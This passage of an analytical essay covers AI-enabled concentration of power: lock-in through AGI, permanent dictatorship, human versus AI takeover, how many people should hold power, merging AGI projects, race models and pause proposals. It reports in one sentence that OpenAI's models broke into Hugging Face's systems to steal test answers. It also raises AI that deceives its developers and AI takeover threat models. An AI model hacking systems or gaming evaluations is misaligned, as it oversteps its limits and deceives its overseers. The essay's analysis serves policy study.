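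These are good reasons to doubt that competition alone would disempower all of humanity, but the alternative is rule by a few owners, which would still be unequal. If a group is small enough to agree on how to save itself, it can also agree on how to exclude everyone else. Davidson accepts that elites could gain extreme power in this way without trying to seize it, just by letting markets and competition continue.

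Owners might not be as secure as he suggests, either. Property rights depend on the state to enforce them, and power can leave the people who formally hold it. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what they collect. But British kings resisted losing that power. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. If this history is a guide, today's presidents and chief executives would resist becoming figureheads.

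Davidson also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair reply to anyone who cares only about results, but a relational egalitarian would want people to be able to contest those decisions and take them back. Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with more evidence and better AI than people have now, but this time helps only those who still have some power when they decide to act.

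Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds gradual disempowerment implausible for a different reason. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that reinforce the decline but omit those that would slow it, and that they imagine a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it years before it can. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as the technology itself.

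Expectations can also have the opposite effect, as when students stop training for jobs they think AI will take. Opposition is also likely to be stronger in some countries than in others, so a country that slowed down under public pressure might fall behind one that ignored its public. Resistance would still be most effective early, while companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. People could use that bargaining power to secure votes, shares in AI companies or legal rights that would be much harder to win later.

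## Permanent rule and the number of people who should hold power

People who failed to secure such rights in time could once hope to outlive their rulers. Dictators died, their heirs quarrelled and their armies lost wars, so even the worst regimes of the twentieth century mostly fell or softened within a few decades. If AI removed these limits on how long a regime could last, whoever gained control first might keep it for good. The character and number of those people would then matter a great deal.

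### Why past dictatorships ended

In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. If such regimes always decay quickly, they are terrible for people living under them but do not threaten the whole future, but if they fell by accident, later dictators could learn from their mistakes.

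Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because the founder's heirs may not be ruthless enough to keep what they inherit. In a later Econlib post (2010), he argued that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation believed in it only half-heartedly. He claimed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, beginning with active dissidents, and stayed in power. Nobody can test that claim, and it leaves out the economic troubles that gave Gorbachev reasons to reform.

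Foreign rivals make succession harder for a totalitarian state. If it hides the outside world from its future leaders, it falls behind other countries, but if it lets them see how people live elsewhere, they may lose faith in the regime. Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for such a government. He warned that "unification itself is the greater threat", whereas Bostrom hoped that a singleton would protect people from catastrophe.

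### How AI could make rule permanent

Lock-in happens when one set of values or rulers becomes permanent or nearly so. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought paper, the philosopher William MacAskill takes a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, a dynasty that rewrote its laws every year would still have locked in its own rule if nobody else could ever win power.

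MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution forever. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give that AGI authority over the AI systems and robots that serve as soldiers and police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the power would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

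Such a system could protect good laws as well as bad ones, and two countries could use one to enforce a peace treaty. But people cannot always tell which of their laws are bad. If Americans had built such a system in 1789, it would have enforced a constitution that protected slavery.

Rulers could also preserve themselves. In another of MacAskill's examples, Stalin uploads his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, and gives every post in the Politburo, the police and the army to a copy. His death would not cause a succession crisis, because a copy would take over. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect.

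*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) lists resistance at home and competition from abroad as the other limits on how long such regimes have lasted. AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised, and obedient machines would not mutiny. MacAskill thinks a long-lived dictatorship might eventually need neither, because it could choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, who make up the next generation, so that they sincerely supported their ruler.

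A rough calculation shows why a regime would have to overcome all these limits to become permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, with 2 percentage points from succession crises, 2 from foreign rivals and 1 from revolt. It would last twenty years on average. AI that ended succession crises and revolts but left the foreign rivals in place would raise the average to fifty years. To have an even chance of surviving a thousand years, the regime would need an annual risk of no more than about 0.07 per cent.

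Foreign rivals may therefore be the last protection against permanent rule, which is a reason to want more than one power with AGI. But they would not protect anyone if defence became much easier than attack, because several dictators could then each hold their own territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space, where the first owner of a star system could perhaps keep it for ever.

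Robin Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it doesn't help anyone living before then. More usefully, he argued that immortality alone is far from enough to make values stable or let anyone take over, since an immortal ruler can still lose a war or change their values. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that an immortal leader might corrupt institutions designed for mortal ones. Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, acknowledged that the case for it is incomplete, calling his own earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

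Estimates of the risk are low but not negligible. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, which published Clare's article, estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1 per cent, using what it called a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are compatible with nonplus's 23 per cent, because that estimate assumes obedient superintelligence and includes rulers who would mostly leave people alone.

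### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

Permanent rule by a good person would be much less frightening than permanent rule by Stalin. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that the ruler would probably be good, or become so. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

According to the essay, most people wish others more good than harm, and their behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Past rulers risked torture and death if they lost power, needed their subjects' labour, and relied on advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. That ruler could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, and would have centuries to reconsider their beliefs with help from an honest and extremely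 capable adviser. On this view, power has corrupted people because they had to compete for it, and secure power would tend to make them better.

The essay supports this with cases in which rulers did harm out of need or ignorance. Russian nobles seem to have treated their serfs worst when they were facing financial ruin. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He slaughtered so many animals to do it that he crippled production for years, a problem that a superintelligent adviser would have spotted at once.

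This evidence is weak. The essay's claims about serfdom come entirely from AI models' answers to its author's questions, and the author describes the support from psychology as indirect. Psychologists can study only people with limited and temporary power, and historians can study only rulers who could be overthrown. If secure power is different in kind, neither the experiments nor the histories can show how people would behave with it. That uncertainty counts against the proposal, because people could not reverse it if the theory turned out to be wrong.

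The author estimates that if one powerful person controls a superintelligence, there is a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad ones, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist. If the chance of a very bad result is 5 per cent, the gamble has a negative expected value for anyone who thinks that result is more than 19 times as bad as the good one is good. An eternity of deliberate cruelty could easily be that bad. The author would rather nobody built AGI until people understood it better, and recommends concentrating power only as a less dangerous alternative to giving many people AI that can invent weapons and improve itself.

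Critics of this view also appeal to history. King Leopold II ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to obtain rubber. His character was the same in both places, but the Congolese, unlike the Belgians, had no means of restraining him. The essay's answer is that he wanted the rubber, and a ruler with unlimited wealth would not need to exploit anyone. But American settlers took Native Americans' land even though they did not need their labour. A ruler who needs nothing from people may see them as an obstacle, or may create new beings and prefer them.

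One reader of the essay objected that ordinary evil consists of harming others for a small gain, so gaining from their cruelty does not excuse past rulers. The author replied that gain would no longer be a motive, and that slightly more empathy than sadism would be enough to produce a good future on average. Suppose a ruler values a benefit to other people at a thousandth of an equal benefit to themselves. The ruler will help whenever others gain more than a thousand times what the ruler gives up. If helping means giving up almost nothing, even this little goodwill is enough.

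The calculation fails if the ruler has other uses for the same resources, or has firm ideas about what is good for people. A religious ruler might sincerely wish everyone well and therefore forbid every other religion. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. He writes that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If Caplan is right, making those rulers more secure would not have removed their main motive for brutality.

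The essay attributes most of the deaths under dictatorships to incompetence, especially unintended famines. But some of the worst famines followed from forced collectivisation, which was itself an attempt to remake society, so famines do not settle the dispute. A ruler with superintelligence could remake society without starving anyone, and would meet no resistance if the ruler designed the citizens to agree. The essay judges a future partly by whether its inhabitants approve of it, but any government would pass that test if its ruler had designed the inhabitants to approve.

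### Who wins power and who contradicts the winner

Even if most people would rule well, the person who wins absolute power will not be a random choice. Suppose 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and a malevolent person is twenty times as likely as anyone else to seize power. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then

0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 17%

An orderly process that gave malevolent people no advantage would leave the chance at 1 per cent. The essay accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but expects the benefits of security to outweigh this in most cases. That could be true of a vain or greedy winner but, by the essay's own account, not of a sadist, who might only get better at cruelty with more time and knowledge.

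Fanatics are a separate problem, because they may not be selfish or cruel by temperament. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant argued that fanatics and malevolent people pose the worst risks, and that a conqueror who was neither would have no reason to inflict extreme suffering for its own sake. A conqueror might also listen to arguments and make compromises. Fanatics are less likely to, and technology could make their certainty permanent. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a religious zealot might choose to make their faith immune to any future evidence. The essay on secure power argues that rulers are unlikely to bind themselves in this way, because they would lose some of their freedom. That seems reasonable for a curious ruler, but it seems a poor prediction for a zealot, who may see the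 freedom to lose faith as a temptation.

The hope that rulers will improve also depends on someone telling them when they are wrong. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a dictator could end up surrounded by people who rely on them completely and do not dare to argue. An AI adviser might do better, because the essay says a superintelligence would probably flatter its ruler only on request, and a ruler who asked for flattery would remember asking. But many people choose pleasant company over honest company, and one early request for flattery could shape centuries of advice.

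Honest advice also might not lead different rulers to the same conclusions. According to the essay, most people who reflected for long enough would probably arrive at roughly libertarian utilitarianism, a concern for everyone's freedom and welfare, though they would keep a generous share for themselves. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, but they do not find this a convincing reason to expect agreement about the best use of vast resources. For example, two people who both want a poor village to have clean water may want to use a galaxy's resources in entirely different ways.

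### Human takeover and AI takeover

Some people would accept these risks because they think rule by AI would be worse. Davidson questions this ranking in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

Davidson begins his argument with how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both during their lives. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and can watch it much more closely than anyone can a child. Davidson finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He therefore expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human does.

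But an AI that seized power would not be typical, because its developers' attempts to align it would have failed. Davidson illustrates this with two curves, one for the values of AIs and one for those of people. The AI curve has a better average but a wider spread. If only AIs and people with sufficiently bad values seize power, the wider spread can make the AIs that do so worse than the people who do. The figures below are invented to show this effect. They assume that values are normally distributed, higher numbers are better, and any AI or person below −1 seizes power.

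| Who might seize power | Average of all | Standard deviation | Average of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −2.8 |
| People, if they differ little | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| People, if they differ as much as AI systems | 0 | 3 | −3.1 |

The comparison thus depends on how much people differ from one another. Davidson thinks they differ a great deal, and that the sort of person who takes over the world may well be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. People can also want revenge or enjoy others' pain, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torment anyone. He adds that the curves exaggerate the danger from AI, because an AI with fairly good aims might still seize power if it doesn't respect human control.

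Davidson also gives reasons to think AI takeover would be worse than a human dictatorship. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks in automated environments that reward efficiency rather than kindness, and an AI ruler with such values might fill the universe with something worthless. A human dictator, once secure, would have less reason to mistreat people, which is the same hope as in the essay on secure power. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

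That conclusion is fragile because it rests largely on the good behavior of models that cannot yet take over. A model might behave well because it has good values or because it has learned what its developers reward, and Davidson himself notes that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AI for tricking them. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* reported that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has strong enough evidence to justify helping one kind of takeover to prevent the other.

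### How many people should hold power

If one ruler is a gamble, sharing power among more people might improve the odds. *The value of moral diversity* asks how many powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future. Its central model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, divides them into three types:

- bodhisattvas (a Buddhist term for beings who seek enlightenment for the sake of all), who want to fill the universe with flourishing life of many kinds;
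- rivals, who want equally large resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or a universe that nobody touches;
- easygoers, who want a pleasant life in this galaxy and care little about the rest.

After an intelligence explosion, the powerholders bid for space. The easygoers buy what is nearby, and the other two types divide the distant galaxies, which contain nearly all the resources. The future achieves a share of its possible value equal to the bodhisattvas' share of those galaxies. If no powerholder wants the galaxies for a good purpose, that share is roughly zero.

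Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas, q the proportion who are rivals, and n the number of powerholders. The chance that at least one of them belongs to either type is 1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ. When at least one does, the bodhisattvas can expect p/(p + q) of the distant resources, so the expected value is

V = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ]

Forethought then adds destroyers, any one of whom would reduce the value to zero, for example by starting a ruinous race through space. If a proportion d of people are destroyers, V is multiplied by (1 − d)ⁿ, the chance that none of the n people is a destroyer. The table's figures are illustrative and are calculated from the model, with bodhisattvas and rivals each at 1 in 10,000 and destroyers, where they exist, at 1 in 100,000.

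| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

At first, adding people helps because it makes the group more likely to include a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly includes one, further members add no value on average, but each might be a destroyer. At these rates, the best number is about 15,000.

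Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because others would see the danger and prevent it. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that destroyers had this ability, 100,000 powerholders would achieve about 47 per cent on average, and 10,000 would achieve about 43 per cent. The right number of powerholders therefore depends on whether defence can stop a single attacker, as did the argument about open access to AGI.

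The model and the essay on secure power use different standards of success, so the model's far worse results for a single ruler are not directly comparable with the essay's 90 to 99 per cent chance of success. An easygoing ruler who made everyone on Earth rich and free would count as a success in the essay but score almost nothing in the model. Someone who cares mainly about people living decent lives therefore has less reason to worry about a single ruler than the table suggests, while someone who thinks most possible value lies in distant galaxies has much more reason to worry.

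Forethought also argues for having many powerholders because they could jointly fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on their own favourite project. If a thousand people each contribute one unit, everyone gets as much from the shared good as they gave up, and with more contributors everyone gains. The weaker the shared interest, the more contributors it takes for everyone to gain. Forethought guesses that the benefits of adding powerholders continue up to about a million.

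Powerholders could also improve one another's judgement. Going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred would provide most of the benefit of having equals who can argue back. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who will develop a rare but important moral idea, and Forethought expects adding people to help in this way until the group reaches about 10,000.

From these arguments, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing slower changes, such as rising wealth inequality, that would leave power with more people.

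The range depends heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimate for how many people are bodhisattvas runs from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. The assumption that powerholders are as varied as humanity is also unlikely to be true, since people who seize power together probably share a background and an ideology. If 10,000 powerholders were so alike that every hundred counted as one person, the expected value in the table would fall from 43 per cent to 1 per cent.

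The model also omits most of what egalitarians care about. A million powerholders would be about one person in 8,000, and everyone else would have no power. Forethought acknowledges that extreme concentration is unfair, and that the ways of achieving it are often illegitimate and tend to select bad people. It thinks these considerations favour spreading power more widely, and that the best number of powerholders overall is probably above its range.

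Finally, each powerholder in the model has a separate share of resources rather than a vote. One bodhisattva among 10,000 powerholders can therefore do great good with a ten-thousandth of the universe, but would be outvoted if the group decided everything by majority. A world government that decided everything this way could have billions of voters and still waste the rare good ideas that make large numbers valuable in the model. It would waste fewer of them if it left minorities some resources of their own, but it would need to keep those resources too small, or too well guarded, for a destroyer to use them against everyone else.

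## One development project or several

A government can influence how many organisations build AGI, though it cannot decide how many people will hold power after an intelligence explosion. The United States could merge its leading developers into a national project, or close all but one of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having a single project with keeping several. By "Western" they mostly mean American.

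### What a merger would change

A company that expects a competitor to launch next month has a reason to cut its safety tests short. A merger would remove this pressure between domestic developers. Forethought expects less racing at home as a result, but perhaps not much less, because teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits for safety, since companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

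A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling developers' chips should speed up American development and widen the American lead, which could allow the United States to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence and still be ahead. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to hold the Americans back. A single project would also be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause.

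A merger would probably make model weights harder to steal. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to.

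They also expect that the government could provide or require good enough security for several companies. That would take a large improvement. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and no fix would raise them to level four or five within a few months. A thief also needs to steal from only one company. If three companies have equally good models and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. A merger would therefore make theft more likely only if the merged project were nearly three times as likely to lose its weights as each separate company.

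If there were only one project, people outside it would probably get worse AI, and get it later, because a monopoly doesn't have to win customers by offering better products sooner and at lower prices. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but it could withdraw that permission at any time. Competition does less to ensure access than this comparison suggests, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely and still keep their strongest models to themselves.

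Finally, a single project would be closer to the government. The president's attention is limited, so five projects could not all have the ties to the White House that one would have. The project would gain resources beyond AI, and the country would lose a centre of power independent of the state. A coup would also be easier without rival developers to check the project's AI. Rules could limit the project's contact with officials and ban it from lobbying or investing in the media, but Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

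They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure of this, but more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. They think the number of projects matters less than whether either arrangement is well designed.

Whether one project is better than several depends heavily on how likely AI is to seize power for itself, a risk that Hadshar and Davidson put below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a tenth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 8 per cent, the merger would reduce it by only 0.8 points, less than the risk it adds. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent would expect a reduction of five points, and should favour the merger if the two outcomes are equally bad.

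Some people want to merge the projects now because they expect it to happen anyway and would rather shape it early. Forethought doubts that it is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. If one company began to pull away from the rest, the government could make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips.)

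### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim that fewer racers means more safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

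A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

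s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With µ = 1 and enmity 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

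| Enmity | What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces risk in every version of the model. Having fewer teams also reduces risk when teams know either nobody's capability or everybody's, but it can increase risk when each team knows only its own. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk in that last case is 3 per cent for two teams and only 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

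Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. When teams know all of these capabilities, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take almost no precautions. Public rankings of AI models, in which the top three companies are a few points apart, may bring the real race closer to this case.

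The model supports a merger less strongly than it seems to. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut corners and full precautions always work, so a single project is perfectly safe by assumption. Real engineers might take every known precaution and still fail. The model also leaves out people outside the race, who might suffer under a winner whose AI worked exactly as intended.

An American merger would still leave China in the race and might raise enmity. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company compete with enmity 0.3 and µ = 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability. The risk is 44 per cent. If the Americans merged and enmity stayed the same, the two remaining teams would take full precautions. But if the merger raised enmity to 1 by turning a commercial rivalry into a national one, the risk would rise to 50 per cent.

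### Racing now to pause later

Some people want the United States to race ahead in AI so that it can slow down later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced people in Washington, argued that "a healthy lead" would let the country give up some of its advantage to work on alignment, and would also let it negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A single project could carry out Aschenbrenner's plan more easily than several companies could if it had a bigger lead, better security and no domestic rivals.

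Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the United States might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. War could break out because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might also attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues concede that two nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over what looks like harmless research, but think a government might take the risk if it expected to be dominated if it did not.

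They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China to wait while the United States builds superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or be defeated without inflicting losses that Americans couldn't bear. It also requires Washington to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. And an American monopoly could put a dictator in power in the United States.

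Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine whether racing serves even a selfish country. The usual view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Usual view | Their revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
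| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

A race between two countries is worth less because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A country that races alone also gains less, because its lead may not bring dominance. Rivals can steal its model weights, train on its models' output or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes safety research less useful. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and finding a danger in testing achieves little if nobody is willing to stop.

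Even with these payoffs, racing never leaves a country worse off as long as the other country's choice is fixed. It gets 3 either way if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. The case for restraint therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability q if this country does, and with probability r if it does not. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q and restraint 3 − 3r, so restraint is better if r is less than two-thirds of q. If China would be 90 per cent likely to race against a racing America, restraint pays only if it lowers that chance below 60 per cent. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, so the threshold is an illustration.)

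There is some reason to think China would respond to restraint. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. This evidence is limited, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. But if China is not yet racing, an American Manhattan Project for AI could persuade it to start.

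### Building no superintelligence for now

A third option is for nobody to build superintelligence until people understand it better. This appeals to some people who fear proliferation and some who fear concentration, because in the meantime they would not have to worry about who gets hold of it or trust whoever controls it. Even the essay predicting that an all-powerful ruler would turn out well recommends waiting first.

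An agreement between countries would need verification, so that each could check the others' compliance, and enforcement, so that cheating would leave a country worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Economic sanctions, an obvious candidate, might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme. The difficulty of enforcement is the greatest weakness of a pause, because if every country but one kept its promise, the one that cheated could become the sole controller that the pause was meant to prevent.

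Countries could also deter one another without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, hack it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they warn that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. They also warn that a country might bomb a data centre because it mistakenly believed a rival was training a forbidden model there.

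Neither approach is likely to last for ever. Better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and many would try. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries by 2020. A pause is therefore most useful if people spend the time on alignment, defences and fair institutions. Countries could share safety research even if they agreed on nothing else, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

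A pause gives no one new power over others, but it leaves existing inequalities in place and delays benefits that some people urgently need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He nevertheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He is proposing much less than a pause, since he expects that progress would still seem fast.

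### National control and calls for a slowdown in 2026

America's leading developers were still separate companies in December 2026, but the government had shown that it could have the final say over what they released without owning them. Before the June export controls shut down Claude Fable 5, officials telephoned Amodei about the flaw in its safeguards. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, he explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model, and they complained that he was not taking the matter seriously enough.

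Commentators disagreed about whether the government should go further. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer observed that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that comparisons with nuclear weapons were leading AI policy astray. Ackerman, by contrast, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Nationalisation would replace unelected owners with a government that voters can dismiss, but it would also give the head of that government direct control of a technology that could make voters unnecessary.

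Amodei prefers to regulate separate companies. He proposed that outside testers examine new models and that the government be able to block those with unacceptable risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation, he argues that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If he is right, good rules could provide much of the safety of a merger without the monopoly. But rules can also favour the companies that ask for them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

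Calls for a joint slowdown grew during the summer. In June Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies then signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Fortune (2026) explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

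In a September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Within a day, Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

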